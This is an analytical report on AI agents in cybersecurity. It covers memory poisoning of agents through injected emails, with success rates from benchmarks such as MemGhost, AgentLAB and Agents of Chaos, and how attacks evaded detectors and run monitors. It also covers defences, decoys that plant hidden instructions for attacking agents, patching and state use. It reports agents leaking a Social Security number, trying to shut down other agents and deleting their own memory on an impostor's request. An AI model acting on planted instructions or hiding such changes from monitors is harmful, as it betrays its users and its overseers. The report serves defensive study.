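Suppose Fennick has a security agent that examines suspicious emails forwarded by staff, reviews the alarms and decides which ones the technician needs to see. One Tuesday, a clerk forwards a message apparently from the firm that maintains the backup program. According to the message, the program will also run in the afternoons for the next few weeks, from the file-sharing machine.

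The agent finds no dangerous link or attachment and marks the message as harmless. It also saves a short note that afternoon logins by the backup program are expected. The note does not record that the information came from an outside email. Five days later, the mail system automatically deletes the message.

The following Tuesday, an intruder uses the backup key on the file-sharing machine at three in the afternoon. This doesn't match the agent's record of normal logins, so an alarm goes off. The agent then looks up the backup program in its memory, finds the note and closes the alarm.

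On the day of its mistake, the agent had a genuine alarm and its own note, and it read nothing hostile. Closing the alarm was reasonable if the note was true.

### What memory changes

Without persistent memory, the attack would work only if the false message was in the agent's context when the intruder logged in. Suppose each message has a 5% chance of fooling the agent, and the attacker sends one a day for 30 days. If the agent's memory is cleared every night, only the message sent on the day of the intrusion matters, so the attacker's chance of success is 5%. If the agent keeps its notes, the chance that they contain at least one false note after 30 days is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. The real figure would probably be lower, since an agent that rejects one message is likely to reject similar ones, and 30 strange messages might attract attention.

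The note can also mislead agents that never saw the email. If the agent that manages Fennick's accounts uses the same memory store, it might retrieve the note and extend the backup key's permissions to cover the afternoon run. Protecting that second agent better against hostile email would not prevent this.

*Taming OpenClaw* (2026) notes that memory poisoning is difficult to attribute once the original injection has disappeared. Fennick's log for the second Tuesday shows an alarm, a retrieved note and a decision. To find the cause, an investigator would have to trace the note to the session in which the agent wrote it, and then to an email that no longer exists.

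Some of this trail can survive. *MemSecBench* (2026) traced planted rules from storage to use in several memory systems. In one run, a Hermes agent applied a planted rule and cited the database row that contained it. The row's timestamps would lead an investigator to the session in which the rule was stored, but if the agent had read 40 emails in that session, the investigator would still have to work out which one planted the rule.

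### AgentLAB's long-horizon attacks

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that unfold over several turns, with 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. Most earlier security tests used a single hostile message. In the memory-poisoning cases, the attacker hid false user preferences in routine material such as emails and product descriptions. The agent later received a request that it would normally refuse, and the false preferences made the request look acceptable.

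The table gives the attack success rates for four of the six models.

| Model | Single injected message | Injection over several turns | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 38.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never carried out an injected task, but memory poisoning worked on it in more than a third of cases. The tasks differ between columns, so the exact size of the gap means little. Still, a good score on prompt injection is clearly weak evidence of resistance to memory poisoning. These models are about a year old or more, and newer ones may do better.

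A simple defence against memory poisoning is to repeat the user's request at every turn. This cut the attack's success rate to 8.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only to 56.8% on GPT-4o.

### MemGhost

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, set a stricter standard for success. An attack succeeded only if a single email made the agent store a false memory, the agent's visible reply did not reveal this, and the memory changed the agent's behaviour in a later session. They trained a small model, MemGhost, against a stand-in agent to write the emails. They then sent one email for each of 56 new cases and could not try again after seeing the target's reaction.

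When OpenClaw ran GPT-5.4 and checked mail in the background, the attack met all the conditions in 49 of 56 cases (87.5%). The agent's reply revealed nothing about the attack in any of the 56 cases, including the seven where it did not fully succeed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's agent kit, the attack met all the conditions in 71.4% of cases. When a user asked for the mail check in conversation, the rates were lower, at 75.0% for GPT-5.4 and 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

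Five kinds of hand-written attack failed every time on these two models, so a company that tested its agent only with familiar attacks would have concluded it was safe. However, the researchers placed the emails directly in a test mailbox, and a spam filter might have stopped some of them. They also used a single agent with a single user, so the results do not show how far a false memory would spread.

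MemGhost's emails got past several existing defences. A detector that inspected each email missed 91.6% of them. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside material still stored the false memory in 49.1% of cases. A monitor that reviewed the agent's whole run missed 93.5% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% of those on Anthropic's kit.

Asking the agent to report what it had checked and done took far fewer resources and often exposed the attack. On OpenClaw, the attack's full success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8% with GPT-5.4, but only from 48.2% to 23.2% with Sonnet 4.6. OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so someone has to read the report and delete the entry. That is unlikely to happen when the agent checks mail at night.

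### Two weeks with six live agents

For *Agents of Chaos*, 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents that had email, chat accounts, persistent memory and a command line. They found at least ten significant security breaches. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do, and they did not record every failed attempt, so the count cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

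In one case, an outsider persuaded an agent to help write a set of rules for its chat server. The agent saved a link to the rules in its memory, and the outsider could still edit them. Later edits led the agent to try to shut down other agents and to remove people from the server. The agent also gave the link to a second agent without being asked. The link in memory did not change, so a search for suspicious new entries would have missed the edits.

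Another agent refused to give an outsider the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails, but disclosed the number when the outsider asked for the email itself. The agent could read the mailbox but did not check who was entitled to see its contents, so the outsider needed no hidden instruction or false memory.

Attackers can also exploit an agent's lack of access to past conversations. One agent recognised an impostor who had taken its owner's display name, because the impostor's account number had not changed. When the same person opened a new private channel, the agent could not see the earlier exchange. It accepted the impostor as its owner and deleted its own memory files on request. In another case, an agent warned a second agent that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and both became more cautious. Giving every agent a separate memory would stop some false facts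 from spreading, but it would also stop warnings like this one.

The agents also resisted some attacks. One agent rejected a series of injections, including encoded text, instructions inside an image and more than 14 variations on false claims of authority. As in the MemGhost tests, crude attacks failed, but a patient or specially trained attacker might have succeeded.

### Recording where each memory came from

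Fennick's agent might have kept the alarm open if its note had included the words "according to an outside email". Source tracking records where every memory entry came from. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory store for several agents that records which agent created an entry, how it arrived and every later change. If an attacker deceives one agent, the owner can isolate everything that agent wrote.

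An agent can easily lose the record of where a claim came from when it summarises. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, found that models rewrote claims from outside sources as the user's own habits or established procedures. When a small open-weight model wrote the memories, up to 93.3% of the attacks in one set led to an unauthorised action. Content filters have little to detect once a summary has removed the suspicious wording. They helped in some tests, but 51.8% of attacks still succeeded in a set based on records of agents at work.

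*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes two other ways to hide a memory entry's untrusted origin. A trusted tool may repeat an attacker's claim, or several planted entries may appear to confirm one another. Defences that relied on an entry's content or recorded history failed in up to 68% of these attacks.

Both studies propose using ordinary software, which the model cannot overrule, to label content as it arrives and carry the label through every summary. In Louck's system, an untrusted memory can lead to a consequential action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action. The system stopped every attack in tests on eight models, including those by adversaries who knew the design and invented confirmations, and still completed all legitimate tasks. The system of Xu, Xiao and colleagues also blocked every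 unauthorised high-risk action.

These perfect scores depend on correct labels. If an intruder has taken over the real backup supplier's system, a false message will arrive with a trusted label, which is why Louck requires two sources. Someone must also decide in advance which actions are consequential. Fennick might well put payments on the list but forget to include closing alarms. Louck's guarantee does not cover memory shared between agents, or a false answer that leads a person to make the mistake.

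Requiring user confirmation probably reduces an agent's usefulness more in practice than in tests. In the experiments by Xu, Xiao and colleagues, the legitimate tasks came with the user's confirmation already recorded. At a real company, someone has to stop and give that confirmation, and may become careless after many requests.

### Shadow memory and its rivals

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor called ShadowMem. A small separate model keeps security notes, the shadow memory, as the agent works. Before each action, the model checks the proposed step against these notes. For example, it might record that a document is confidential, then that a recipient works for another company, and block an email that would send the document to that recipient.

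The table compares ShadowMem with other defences against injections spread over several turns. The agents in it ran GPT-4o-mini, an older model that is easy to deceive.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 98.2% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 59.4% | 98.2% |
| Repeating the user's request | 64.9% | 71.4% |
| Classifier for injected instructions | 24.3% | 35.7% |
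| IPIGuard, which filters tool output through another model | 56.8% | 0% |
| ShadowMem | 59.5% | 0% |

Marking content as trusted or untrusted added little overhead but didn't protect the agent, because the model could still follow instructions inside the markers. The classifier blocked most attacks, but it also blocked most of the agent's ordinary work. ShadowMem's advantage over IPIGuard is small. The percentages appear to come from a test of 37 ordinary tasks, so the difference between 56.8% and 59.5% is one task. ShadowMem tied IPIGuard with a second model and led by three tasks with a third.

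In a separate test, a malicious user asked for a series of steps that looked harmless one by one but added up to theft or sabotage. ShadowMem cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8.3% and let the agent complete 94.4% of legitimate tasks. Attackers who knew how it worked succeeded 12.5% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for those who could also read its notes and used a stronger model to revise their requests. In one success, the attacker supplied innocent explanations for everything suspicious that the monitor was about to record, and the monitor had no way to check them. The percentages fit a test of 24 attacks, in which 8.3% would be two successes and 25% would be six.

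ShadowMem would probably not have protected Fennick. It excludes memory poisoning from the threats it covers, and its own notes start empty with each new task. On the second Tuesday, its input would have been a genuine alarm and a note that the agent already trusted.

### The FBI's rule on untrusted input

In its notice of 5 December, the FBI recommends that any internal system that reads untrusted outside material, such as emails, invoices or customer tickets, be unable to make payments, modify records or change system settings without human validation. This restriction has to be part of the system's architecture. It then does not depend on detecting the deception, because even an attacker who completely deceives the model cannot get paid until a person agrees.

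The rule does not cover disclosure, so it would not have prevented the leak of the Social Security number. It is also unclear whether an agent's own memory counts as a record. If it does, a person must approve every note, which removes much of the benefit of memory. If it does not, the agent can save the false note about the backup program without approval. The security agent would remain restricted in later sessions, but the agent that manages Fennick's accounts might never read outside material itself, so the rule, read literally, would let it act on the false note without asking anyone.

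An adaptive attacker would try to deceive the person who gives approval. None of the experiments above measures how often that would work, and Xu, Xiao and colleagues explicitly leave it out. Fennick's duty manager, who approved 200 recommendations in a row, would be a promising target.

The rule also takes staff time. If customers send Fennick 200 booking changes a day and a clerk needs one minute to check each, approval takes more than three hours a day. For a security agent, the delay may be worse than the staff time. The same FBI notice advises companies to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, but an agent that does this after reading an intruder's traffic is changing settings based on untrusted material.

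### Deceiving an attacking agent

Xu and colleagues point out that agents used for attack can be deceived in the same ways. Inside Fennick's network, nearly everything an intruder's agent reads comes from the company it is attacking, including file names, login messages and documents. Defenders can plant false passwords or decoy machines. A false fact that the agent stores may also mislead helper agents that share its memory.

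Some evidence comes from tests on Hermes, the agent that several intruders used. MemGhost's emails fully succeeded in 82.1% of background cases on Hermes with GPT-5.4, although they had not been trained on Hermes. But Hermes was acting as a personal assistant reading mail in those tests. An agent that expects traps or runs on a different model might be harder to fool, so the figure does not estimate how often defenders would succeed against intruders' agents.

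The defences would also be harder for an attacker to use. Source tracking depends on trusted sources to confirm a doubtful claim, and an intruder has few inside someone else's network. The system used against Taiwan rechecked its findings, and an agent can likewise test a stolen password by trying it, but if the password is a decoy, the test raises the alarm. Human approval would bring back the labour the agent was meant to save. The operators who attacked Thailand's finance ministry had switched off human approval, so nobody was checking whether Hermes had started to follow a false lead.

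## Automated defence and how it meets automated attack

Besides planting false leads for an intruder's agent, Fennick has to find the flaws in its software, install patches, and detect and cut off anyone who still gets in. Agents can now do part of each job, but they have sped up the search for flaws far more than the rest.

### Finding flaws

In August 2025 DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams' systems searched open-source programs for flaws the organisers had planted, and wrote patches without human help. Together they found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task. The organisers had chosen the programs and prepared ways of testing the patches, so success was easier to check than in ordinary software.

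In April 2026 Anthropic greatly expanded the search through Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Within about a month, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives later figures of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, plus 5,500 that Anthropic found by scanning open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of these have been rated high or critical so far. Anthropic surveyed only some of its partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders cannot check this, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own software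 quietly.

The open-source part is easier to follow. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude proposed a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| A report reached the maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| A report went to the maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
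| The maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source program. Human review is the bottleneck in the upper half of the table, and Anthropic says it has confirmed many flaws it has not had the capacity to report.

The security company VulnCheck judges the same records much more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and calls the result a "staggering failure". Cornelißen compared the two counts and found that the 217 are those of the 629 patches that Anthropic's ledger also marks as fixed. Duplicates jumped from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, which VulnCheck argues shows that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026)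 defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the jump is evidence of double counting, not delay.

VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. A maintainer with two free evenings a week may spend both on a report that leads to nothing. The team behind curl, a widely used file-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed 6 as low-severity flaws and had not yet assessed the other 9. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

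Attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. That is 0.5%, compared with 1.4% of all flaws published in 2026 (1,363 out of about 100,000, by VulnCheck's count). VulnCheck takes the small number of exploited flaws as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but attacks would also be rare if maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers knew of them, which was the project's aim. Two cases are too few to support much of a conclusion either way.

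### From a report to a patch

In May, Schneier was already complaining about how few patches had followed. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserves the dashboard's figures from 22 May: 1,596 reported flaws, of which maintainers had patched 97. By November the patched share had doubled, from 6% to 12%. Yet so many new reports had come in that the number of reported but unpatched flaws had tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. (Anthropic removed duplicates from the November total, which flatters the percentage a little.)

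Patches come faster when the people who find a flaw also control the code. People using Claude Security, a product for business customers, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. In October, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat fixed over 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries (Gonzales, 2026, *IBM and Red Hat Fix 400+ Security Vulnerabilities*). These companies had paid engineers and could decide when a fix was good enough. A volunteer maintainer, by contrast, has to read a stranger's patch line by line. This care is justified because AI-written patches can introduce new risks, according to work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode cited in The Hacker News.

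### Proofs for 123 libraries

Another approach is formal verification, which can rule out a whole kind of flaw in advance. It means writing a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, in a form that another program can check step by step. The proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, not just the inputs somebody thought to test.

Formally verifying software used to be so slow that few people attempted it. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. For some libraries, Claude first had to patch bugs it found.

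The proofs help defenders because a program checks each one and accepts or rejects it, whereas people would have to judge whether each of another 10,000 bug reports was real. But people still have to choose the right property to prove, and the properties are narrow. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. An intruder who logs in with Fennick's backup key doesn't need a memory error, and no proof about the code would stop the login.

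### The patch race

Once a patch exists, defenders race to install it before attackers have a working exploit. Suppose the maker of Fennick's file-sharing program releases a patch, and the companies using the program patch half of their remaining vulnerable machines every 14 days. After t days, the exposed share is 0.5^(t/14). If an exploit appears on day 7, 71% of the machines are still exposed. If it appears on day 1, because an agent worked it out from the patch, 95% are still exposed. To reduce that to 71%, companies would have to patch seven times as fast, halving the number of vulnerable machines every two days.

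| Time to patch half the remaining machines | Exploit appears | Still exposed on that day | Average further exposure per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Day 7 | 71% | 14 days |
| 14 days | Day 1 | 95% | 19 days |
| 2 days | Day 1 | 71% | 2 days |

The last column averages over all machines, counting patched ones as zero. In the first two rows, a machine that is still exposed stays exposed for another 20 days on average (14 ÷ ln 2). Multiplying that by the share of machines still exposed gives the figures in those rows.

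How much faster defenders need to be therefore depends on how quickly attackers can use an exploit. If attackers work through their victims over several weeks, their success depends on the total time machines spend exposed, and a half-life of about ten and a half days is enough to offset the exploit's earlier arrival. If they can try every exposed machine on the first day, companies need the two-day half-life. Agents that attack many organisations at once make the second case more likely.

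The model assumes that everyone patches eventually, at the same steady rate. This assumption favours defenders, because some machines have no technician to patch them. Even so, 35% of the machines in the model are still exposed when Fennick's technician returns from three weeks' holiday, and Fennick's is one of them.

Writing the patch faster does not change any of these numbers, because attackers' and defenders' times are both counted from the day the maker releases it. If an agent writes the patch in an hour instead of a month, both sides start a month earlier but take just as long. The earlier start is valuable when attackers already know the flaw, since they may have been using it throughout that month. But most of the time between release and installation goes on testing the patch, waiting for a quiet night, restarting machines and, for some equipment, getting the supplier's approval.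 Software that updates itself, such as a web browser, avoids much of this delay, which helps explain why so much of the software that remains unpatched is on servers.

More patches can also lengthen the queue. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year before, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). One update can contain hundreds of fixes, so Fennick's technician does not have 20 times the work. But each update changes more of the system and so can break it in more ways.

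### The NSA outage and the cost of haste

On 17 November 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence, began to have trouble with NSANet, the internal network its staff use to exchange classified information. The disruption lasted three days. Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, reports that the agency staggered arrivals at its headquarters because logging in put the most strain on the network. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed patches for PHP, a common programming language, saying that some systems did not "come back up when you patch them as expected" (quoted in Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports the same cause from several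 other sources.

The NSA's own statement mentions only "scheduled routine maintenance" and says critical work was unaffected. Both accounts would be accurate if staff used a planned maintenance period to install patches that had become urgent, but the NSA has not said so. It is also not known whether AI or a person found the PHP flaw. An agency with many specialists could not restart its machines as planned, so the outage is a fairly good example of the disruption patching can cause. It is a weaker example of how AI has changed patching.

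Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration had outages in the same month. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, patches or other malfunctions, and that the US government saw no sign that they were linked. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated attack testing, told The Straits Times that emergency patches now enter core systems within hours, often without full testing, and that this speed is "itself a source of failure".

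Whether to install a patch before testing it depends on how likely attackers are to use the flaw. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of stopping Fennick's bookings for a day, and waiting a week to test it adds a 0.2% chance of an intrusion that stops them for 30 days. The expected loss is 0.02 days from patching at once and 0.06 days from waiting, so Fennick should patch at once. If attackers are 20 times less likely to use the flaw, the expected loss from waiting falls to 0.003 days and Fennick should test first. Most patches can probably wait for testing, because attackers exploit so few flaws. CISA accordingly advises organisations to start with the highest-risk flaws and, where they can't patch quickly, to take the machine out of service or protect it some other way. But in an afternoon, an agent can make a low-risk flaw dangerous enough to justify patching without a test.

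### Detection and its false alarms

Some intruders will get in no matter how fast Fennick patches. CISA recommends watching for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools, and outgoing traffic that is unusual for the machine sending it. It also recommends keeping logs on a separate, protected system, because an intruder who controls a machine can alter any logs stored on it.

Unlike Fennick's technician, an agent can read all of this around the clock. But intrusions are rare, so even a small error rate produces mostly false alarms. If Fennick's systems record 10,000 legitimate logins a day and the agent wrongly flags one in a thousand, it raises ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 in a year that may contain only one intrusion. A person can dismiss most of them in a minute or two each. Automatic containment, which cuts off a compromised account or machine without waiting for a person,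 would lock out ten legitimate users or programs every day.

The case for containment is that people are slow, and an overnight intruder may have finished before Fennick's technician reads the alarms.

### Agents against agents

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) provides some of the evidence missing from tests on undefended networks. It tested attacking agents on three kinds of practice network, first without opposition and then against defending agents that watched the network and responded. The networks included training labs from Hack The Box, eight scenarios of 2 to 30 machines from the MHBench benchmark, and two simulations from the CYBER RANGES platform, one of an enterprise with about 20 machines and one of a military intelligence network with about 15.

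The attackers' success ranged from 41% to 100% without defenders and from 0% to 55% with them. On the military network, a defender running Claude Opus 4.6 contained the attack completely, and the attacker held none of the 15 machines after 48 minutes. On the enterprise network, the same model roughly tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

The enterprise result is more instructive because the defender only partly succeeded. If an attacking agent would otherwise reach a second machine in five minutes, tripling that time gives Fennick fifteen minutes, which is long enough for another program to respond but not for a technician who is asleep.

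A smaller model, which an organisation can run on its own computers, did as well as Opus 4.6 at defending MHBench and the military network. On the enterprise network it detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, ten times as fast as Opus 4.6. In attack, by contrast, Opus 4.6 was far ahead of the other models. If defence really is less demanding, that would help organisations that can't afford the best model or aren't allowed to send their logs to an outside company. The evidence is limited, however, because it comes from only three sets of practice networks.

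In the contest, every successful move between machines relied on credentials, and the quality of the monitoring was the critical factor. The defending agents also made the same kinds of security mistakes as human defence teams. An agent on a network without useful logs will miss an intruder just as a person would. A defender at a real company must also stop attackers without disrupting legitimate users, and a practice network doesn't test this because it has no customers or staff working odd hours.

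### When attackers use the defender's rules

An attacker can learn how an automatic defence behaves by provoking it. If the defence locks a stolen guest account after five failed logins, the intruder's agents will stop at four next time. Many companies buy the same security product and keep its standard settings, so an attacker could test the rules on an unimportant victim, store the results in persistent memory and use them against all the others. Fennick can make this harder by varying the thresholds, but this also makes its own system harder to understand.

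An attacker can also trick a defender into cutting off its own services. An old version of the trick is to type wrong passwords for an employee's username until the account locks. The trick can do more damage when the defender is an agent with more power. Suppose an intruder at Fennick deliberately sets off an alarm by misusing the backup key. The agent revokes the key, as it should, and the nightly backups stop. If nobody issues a new key before the intruder wipes the booking system a week later, Fennick loses a week of bookings that the backups would have preserved had the agent ignored the alarm.

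Exempting vital services from containment removes this danger but makes the exempt machines the best place for an intruder to hide. A more promising compromise lets software take small, reversible steps immediately, such as locking an account for fifteen minutes, and leaves large ones to a person. CISA asks organisations to name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested" containment actions. Testing would at least reveal side effects in advance, such as all the backups stopping when one key is revoked.

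Automatic responses can trigger each other without further action by the attacker. The security agent at Fennick isolates the file-sharing machine. The backup program cannot reach the machine and retries 400 times, which looks like an attack, so the agent revokes its key. Another program detects that backups are failing and starts a replacement server, which the agent does not recognise and also isolates. If each response triggers r further responses on average, and r is below 1, one alarm leads to 1/(1−r) responses in total, which is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. When r is 1 or above, the process on average continues until nothing is left to shut down or someone intervenes.

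People would usually notice halfway through such a sequence that the responses made no sense. Limiting how many machines the agent may isolate per hour gives them time to notice, but it gives the same time to a real intruder who moves faster than the limit.

### Decoys

A decoy is a machine, file or credential that has no legitimate use. An alarm from a decoy is therefore far more reliable than one from an unusual login, and a much better trigger for automatic containment.

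Decoy credentials should be particularly useful against agents, because every successful move in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* relied on stolen credentials. If an intruder's agent finds the key to the machine holding the Fennick bid among five identical-looking decoys and tries all six in random order, it has only a one in six chance of trying the real key first. Trying everything quickly helps an agent in nearly every other situation, but here it makes the agent find the decoys sooner.

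Defenders can also put text in a decoy to mislead the agent that reads it. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese built decoy services whose replies contained hidden instructions for attacking agents. The decoys disrupted or diverted the attack in over 95% of tests. The attacking agents ran on models that are now more than two years old and had no reason to expect such a trap, so the success rate would probably be lower in 2026.

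The one-in-six chance also depends on the decoys looking real. A key that no program has used for a year stands out to an agent that reads the login records, and once one copy of an attacking agent has listed the decoys it knows, every other copy can use that list. Fennick would have to keep changing its decoys and make them look used. Agents could do that work cheaply, as long as Fennick tells its own security agent which keys are false.

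### Which side has the advantage

Security specialists often say that an attacker needs only one route in, while a defender must close them all. If Fennick had 200 machines, each with a 99% chance of being fully patched, the chance that all of them were patched would be 0.99^200, or about 13%. The attacker also chooses when to attack and usually loses little by failing. But after finding an unpatched machine, the attacker has to get through every later step of the intrusion unnoticed, and the defender needs to catch them at only one.

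Defenders also have advantages. They own the code, so they can test it thousands of times without raising an alarm, and one good patch can protect every user of a program. They can see logs from the whole network, while an intruder has to work out its layout from inside. They have also had early access to strong models, since Glasswing's partners could use Mythos Preview before the public could. Vetted security teams can now apply for models with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains. Anne Neuberger, a technology investor and former US deputy national security adviser, told The Straits Times that AI helps attackers but is a more "valuable friend" to defenders of key networks.

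The value of a head start depends on what defenders finish before it ends. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed ones on cyber tasks. About seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported to them. Big companies may have privately done far better with their own software. In the shared software that nearly everyone uses, most of the head start was spent finding and checking flaws.

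In October, Anthropic (2026) announced a new programme for infrastructure and open-source software. It wrote that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws, but conceded that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

The defenders' position may improve over time, because a flaw fixed everywhere is gone for good and formal proofs could keep some kinds of flaw from coming back. However, agents now write a great deal of new code, which brings new flaws. The best single indicator of which side is winning is probably whether the number of serious flaws remaining in important software is falling, which can't be determined from the number of flaws found.

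### The argument over established controls

Some pessimists expect attackers to overwhelm defences. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of agents might within 6 to 12 months build a botnet capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that this was "not a credible warning". He objected that Amodei had not explained how the attack would work, how the botnet would last or how it would escape law enforcement (Johnson, 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*).

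Martin's objection is a good one. The patch race supplies part of the missing explanation, since 95% of the machines running a flawed program could be open to attack on the first day. But the attacker would also have to keep control of them, and the experiments with defending agents suggest that active opposition makes a large difference. A fast attack that does a lot of damage for several days is easier to imagine than lasting control of the internet.

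Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the recent incidents seriously but thinks people are using them as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments" when companies should be hardening their systems. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, argues that companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, and accepts that this will sacrifice some speed and capability. Hartman was talking about companies' own agents, but the same measures work against an intruder's.

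The intrusions of 2026 mostly support them. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, a standard control for years, would probably have stopped the agents' most successful move against Taiwan. CISA's advice on defending against attack kits consists largely of such controls: stronger logins, fewer permissions, divided networks and prompt patching. Most of this advice could have been published ten years ago, though the pessimists can fairly answer that many organisations still have not followed it.

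### Utilities and hospitals

Well-funded companies can follow this advice and add defending agents, so they may well end up safer than before. Regional waterworks and small hospitals may not, because they often depend on old equipment whose makers no longer supply patches, and they cannot easily stop work to install the patches that do exist. Clayton told Congress that old systems are ageing much faster as computer capabilities increase. A machine that was safe enough because nobody would bother to study it loses that protection when an agent can study it for a few dollars.

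Automated defence is also poorly suited to these places. A defending agent needs good logs, which cost money to collect and store, and someone who knows the network well enough to set its limits. Containment is also riskier, because isolating a hospital's laboratory system could delay a transfusion, while isolating a booking server loses Fennick some sales. Hospitals will reasonably be more reluctant to let software isolate systems, so they will respond more slowly.

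Attackers may also turn to these organisations as others become harder to break into. If half of all organisations improved their defences and criminals moved their agents to the other half, the average level of defence would rise while the weaker half suffered more attacks.

Finding more flaws does little to help a hospital that already has a list of patches it can't install. Anthropic's October programme offers infrastructure defenders on-site engineers as well as models, which is closer to what they lack. An engineer who spends a month at a waterworks can replace the default passwords, find out which pump controllers staff are afraid to restart, and schedule a night to restart them. The company had also set up a $35 million fund for open-source security in August, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

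## How states use agents in intelligence and military cyber operations

Like hospitals, governments have old equipment and many uninstalled patches, but they also break into other people's networks. An intelligence service may want the same flaw fixed at home and left open abroad, and it can use agents both to fix the flaw and to exploit it.

### Five kinds of work

| Use | What an agent with memory and tools could take over | What a commander, official or lawyer still decides |
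|---|---|---|
| Defending government networks | Reading logs, comparing them with months of normal activity, isolating machines | Which systems the agent may cut off without asking |
| Finding flaws for later use | Searching software and building exploits | Whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret |
| Gaining and keeping access for espionage | Moving through a network, regaining lost access | Whose network to enter, and whether the information is worth the risk |
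| Preparing disruption | Mapping equipment and updating the plan as the network changes | Whether and when to cause damage |
| Analysing what was collected | Translating, sorting and linking documents | What to believe and what to do about it |

Agents make it harder to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. US officials from several agencies weigh the flaw's intelligence value against the danger to everyone who uses the software. They can do this carefully for a few flaws a month, but not for the several hundred that agents might find. Keeping a flaw secret is also less useful if a rival's agent is likely to find it, which should lead officials to disclose more.

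Spying and sabotage require almost the same access, so an agent that has spent a year copying documents from a power company could start shutting down equipment after one new instruction. Approval to spy should therefore not count as approval to cause damage, even if the agent needs no new tool or password.

Agents may start to select which information analysts see. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes small models that spies could leave on a compromised machine to pick out the most valuable files and send only those. Sending less data lowers the risk of discovery, but if the model overlooks an important document, analysts at headquarters have no chance to notice it.

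### Agents on the US government's own networks

In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promised rapid adoption of agentic AI to "securely scale network defense and disruption", as quoted by Just Security. The word "disruption" means the promise also covers operations against other people's networks.

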